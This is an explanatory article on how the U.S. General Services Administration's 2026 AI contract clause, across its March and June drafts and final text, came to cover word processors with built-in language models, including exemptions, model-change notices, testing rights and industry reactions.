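The 2022 Act and the budget office's purchasing memo, M-25-22, both exempt common commercial products such as word processors. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) kept that exemption in two drafts of a new contract clause but dropped it from the final version, which expressly covers document tools with a built-in language model. The clause, 552.239-7001, sets terms for suppliers whose AI handles government data. GSA negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use to buy commercial products.

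### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6 and planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies can order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used the 2022 Act's definition of an AI system, including its exclusion, so the draft exempted word processors without mentioning them.

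The draft was strict about the AI it covered. Suppliers could use only American AI and could not train models on government data. Within 30 days of winning a contract, they had to disclose every AI system they used to perform it. The AI also could not refuse an agency's request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. If a supplier had trained a specialized assistant to refuse to rank job applicants, perhaps to avoid European duties for hiring tools, it might have had to let US agencies use the assistant for ranking.

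The exemption was uncertain because GSA used one term to define AI and another to decide which contracts needed the clause. The draft required contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase it did not define. A word processor that drafts letters has such capabilities in the ordinary sense, even if the statute doesn't count it as an AI system. An officer might have put the clause in a word-processor contract and left the supplier to argue that most of the duties didn't apply. Contractors warned in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the undefined phrase could cover AI embedded in commercial tools.

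### Two exemptions in June

GSA published a second draft on June 17, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until August 3. The clause now covered only language models that processed government data, instead of AI in general. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the new draft excluded models embedded in common commercial products and models "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase.

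The two exclusions could give different results. If an agency hires a company to repair its buildings, and the company has made a website where staff can ask a language model about progress, the model is incidental to the repairs but isn't part of a common commercial product. If an agency buys an ordinary word processor mainly for its drafting assistant, the assistant isn't incidental, but the June draft would apparently still have exempted it because it is embedded in a common commercial product. M-25-22 would likely cover that purchase, because the agency wants the product primarily for its AI.

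These exclusions mattered a good deal because the requirements extended through the whole supply chain, to developers and operators that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A model developer could therefore have acquired duties because another company sold the developer's model to an agency.

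### What the contractors objected to

Contractors had trouble telling how far the exemptions went, and Letson and colleagues warned that the text did not make the limits clear. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that GSA left "incidental" undefined. The word "common" was also unclear. Microsoft Word is obviously common, but a program for managing court records might be on general sale and have only a few hundred customers.

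Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, read the June exemption as covering secondary and nonessential features. A spelling checker fits that description. A drafting assistant might have fit it in 2023, when few customers had one, but it fits less well once the supplier makes the assistant the focus of its advertising.

It was unclear whether the word "embedded" covered software that calls a model over a network. A word processor that runs a small model on the user's computer plainly has a model embedded in it, but one that sends the text to another company's computers contains only the instructions for reaching a model. On a strict reading, the exemption would have covered only the first, even if the user saw the same assistant in both. That distinction could be justified in a clause about data, since text that stays on the agency's machine is less exposed. But most office assistants use the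 network, so a strict reading would have removed much of the exemption's value.

Contractors were also unsure when a model "processed" government data. An assistant that can search a whole mailbox might count as processing every message in it, or only the ones it retrieves to answer a question. The contractors' coalition, which by August had been renamed the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the ambiguity could lead contracting officers to add the clause as a precaution. This worry is realistic because an officer who wrongly leaves the clause out may expose government data, while the supplier bears most of the cost of including it needlessly.

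In its submission, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the exemptions. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, asked GSA to clarify the scope and phase in the requirements, according to a summary of its comments (PSC, 2026). The council also thought that passing duties down to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was unworkable.

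The largest companies had other priorities. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those concerned about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" that GSA took from President Trump's 2025 order. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

According to OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*, GSA had also asked commenters whether the draft dealt adequately with model changes that could affect government data, outputs or decisions while the contractor stayed the same. The word processor's move from version B to version C, which can rank job applicants, is a change of this kind.

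### The material-feature test

GSA issued the final clause on September 28. Contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from October 19. GSA adopted a different test instead of defining "common" and "incidental". According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent, an "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" or a similar system. The language model must be a material feature, and government data must go into it or come out of it.

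The exclusions that Wiley lists do not depend on whether a product is common or its AI is incidental. The clause is "self-deleting", meaning that it ceases to apply without anyone amending the contract, in two situations:

- the contractor uses language models only in its own internal systems;
- the product has a language model, but the government does not require it, have access to it or use it to process government data.

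An agency can therefore still buy an ordinary word processor without these terms if it has the assistant switched off and keeps it off. Suppliers sometimes turn features on by default, so an agency relying on the second exclusion would be wise to have its contract state that the clause applies again as soon as anyone can use the assistant.

GSA leaves a lot to judgment by using the word "material", which none of the new definitions that Wiley describes covers. The obvious measures conflict. Google's assistant might look minor by price, since it added only one-sixth to the price of a popular business plan, but judging by Google's advertising, it might look like the main attraction.

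Materiality is also an imperfect guide to how much data is at risk. A language model that corrects spelling in the background may process every word an employee types, while a drafting assistant processes only what the employee asks it to work on. The spelling checker is less important but could handle far more government data. GSA could avoid this problem by applying the materiality test only to the "similar systems" at the end of its list, so that any document tool with a language model would count. Wiley's wording of the scope allows either reading.

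The results for the four versions are simpler than these difficulties suggest. The table assumes that an agency buys an ordinary license through GSA and its employees put government data into the software.

| Version | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrects spelling | Exempt | Exempt | Outside the clause without a language model, uncertain with one |
| B, drafts and summarizes | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
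| C, ranks job applicants | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
| D, acts by itself | Exempt if part of the ordinary product | Probably exempt if part of the ordinary product | Covered |

Under both drafts, as under M-25-22, the result for version D could depend on whether the supplier sold the agent separately. The final clause lists agents by name, so that should no longer matter. The clause also covers version B, because it is a document tool with a language model in it, so version C is covered even before any manager discovers that the software can rank people.

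This broad coverage suits a clause about data, because an employee who pastes a confidential memo into a word processor's assistant exposes it in much the same way as one who pastes it into a chatbot. The sixty job applications would be government data, and the supplier would have to delete them permanently when the contract ends, including any copies in indexes and caches. But as far as published accounts show, the clause does not require anyone to check whether version C ranked the applicants fairly.

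### When the model changes

GSA had written detailed duties about model changes in March, while the exemption still kept them away from word processors. The final clause has much the same duties and applies them to office software. Two of the deadlines are unchanged, as Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for technology managers, describes them:

- Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is minor.
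- The supplier must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model perform worse or less truthfully, or that weakens its safeguards.

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a material increase in biased output also triggers the seven-day notice. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm the supplier found. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem, which could be months after the change. A supplier that never tests how its word processor ranks job applicants may never identify increased bias in the rankings.

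The notice requirement also covers only changes that reduce performance. A supplier that switched from GPT-5.5 to the less capable GPT-5.5 Instant might well have to report it, but one that switched the other way would not, even though its word processor might have become much better at judging people.

The evaluation period helps more, because it applies to better models too. An agency that learned of a replacement could spend the 30 days giving the old and new models the same invented job applications and comparing the rankings. It would have to think of testing hiring itself, since the supplier doesn't have to suggest uses to test. But there is no evaluation period if a manager discovers that the existing model can rank applicants, or if the supplier turns version C into version D by giving the same model access to mail and files, because neither case replaces the model.

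Suppliers that license a model from another company have weaker duties when that company retires it. Zava explains that they must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make their best efforts to provide the new model once it is available. On September 30, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on November 30. If a word processor's supplier used that model and waited five business days, it would have told its government customers on October 7. Those customers would still have had 54 days to test a replacement if the supplier made one available promptly. If a developer gave only two weeks' notice, customers could have almost no time to test, even if the supplier complied with the clause.

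The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests without waiting for a change. It can test the system as its employees use it, so the results reflect the whole product and not just the model. The tests can cover bias, safety and anything else the government chooses, and the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools.

Suppliers of systems like version D must offer a summary of the intermediate steps and information sources that the software records, so the agency could check what the agent did. If the agent had opened sixty applications and written to five people, an administrator might see that in the summary even if the manager never mentioned it. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it could show that the agent had chosen five candidates but not why.

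### Reactions to the final text

GSA said it had responded to feedback by clarifying definitions and reducing duplicated work. It also cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted this change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the old requirement was unworkable technically and as a contract term.

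Tillipman also approved of a new definition that resembles one of her own proposals. It covers records that result from the government's use of the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works. For example, a single request to rank applicants for a cybersecurity job reveals little, but an outsider could infer from a log of two hundred such requests that an agency was building a new team.

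Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement that would do much less harm than the drafts. He still thought officials could use its language about objectivity to put political pressure on suppliers. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had a similar concern about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". She supported testing models for bias but did not know what the phrase meant, and thought people would read it in very different ways.

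These critics worried mostly about what the government might do to a model's answers. They did not discuss the lost exemption for word processors in their published remarks, although losing it extends the clause's political language to software that many people use every day. An official who disliked a model's answers could have used the clause against chatbots and specialized tools even with the exemption. Without it, the official can also test the assistant in an ordinary word processor and suspend its use.

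Industry groups remained cautious. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but thought several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a company that sells the same word processor to everyone may need separate arrangements for its federal customers. GSA limited some of the burden. For instance, if the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

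GSA also narrowed the duties that pass down the supply chain, so a subcontractor now has them only if it handles government data. This change is close to what Nvidia had asked for, and it largely removes the old difficulty with the word "embedded". If a word processor sends an agency's text to another company's model, that company handles government data and has the duties. If the word processor's supplier instead downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer never sees the data and should have no duties under the clause.

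### Where the exemption survives

GSA's clause did not change the 2022 Act or M-25-22, which still exempt common commercial products, and it applies only to contracts that include it. According to Alston Privacy, the clause is intended for GSA's government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule. An agency that orders a word processor through one of those contracts should get the new terms, but an agency that buys the same program under its own contract may not.

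When an agency orders a word processor through GSA, the supplier must help it test the software's language model. But M-25-22 exempts the product, so it doesn't require the agency to test the model before buying. If the agency knows that managers rely on version C to choose employees, it has to test the software under M-25-21, the budget office's memo on using AI, and the clause should make that easier. If it doesn't know, it could go three years without using its right to run tests.

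Older contracts are another gap, because contracting officers may add the clause to them but don't have to. An agency that signed a three-year contract for version A in early 2026 could receive version D in 2028 without these terms, even though the clause would cover version D in a new contract.

GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its published regulation before completing the usual rulemaking. It can also rescind the clause without that process. Will reported in early October that GSA planned a formal rule with another public comment period but had set no dates, and Zava still described the rulemaking as upcoming on November 27. Suppliers could use the comment period to ask GSA to restore the word-processor exemption.

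GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, in an update called Refresh 34. By early December the clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks, not long enough to show how contracting officers would interpret "material feature". Zava was already advising private companies to copy the evaluation period into their own software contracts, but warned that they might lack GSA's bargaining power.
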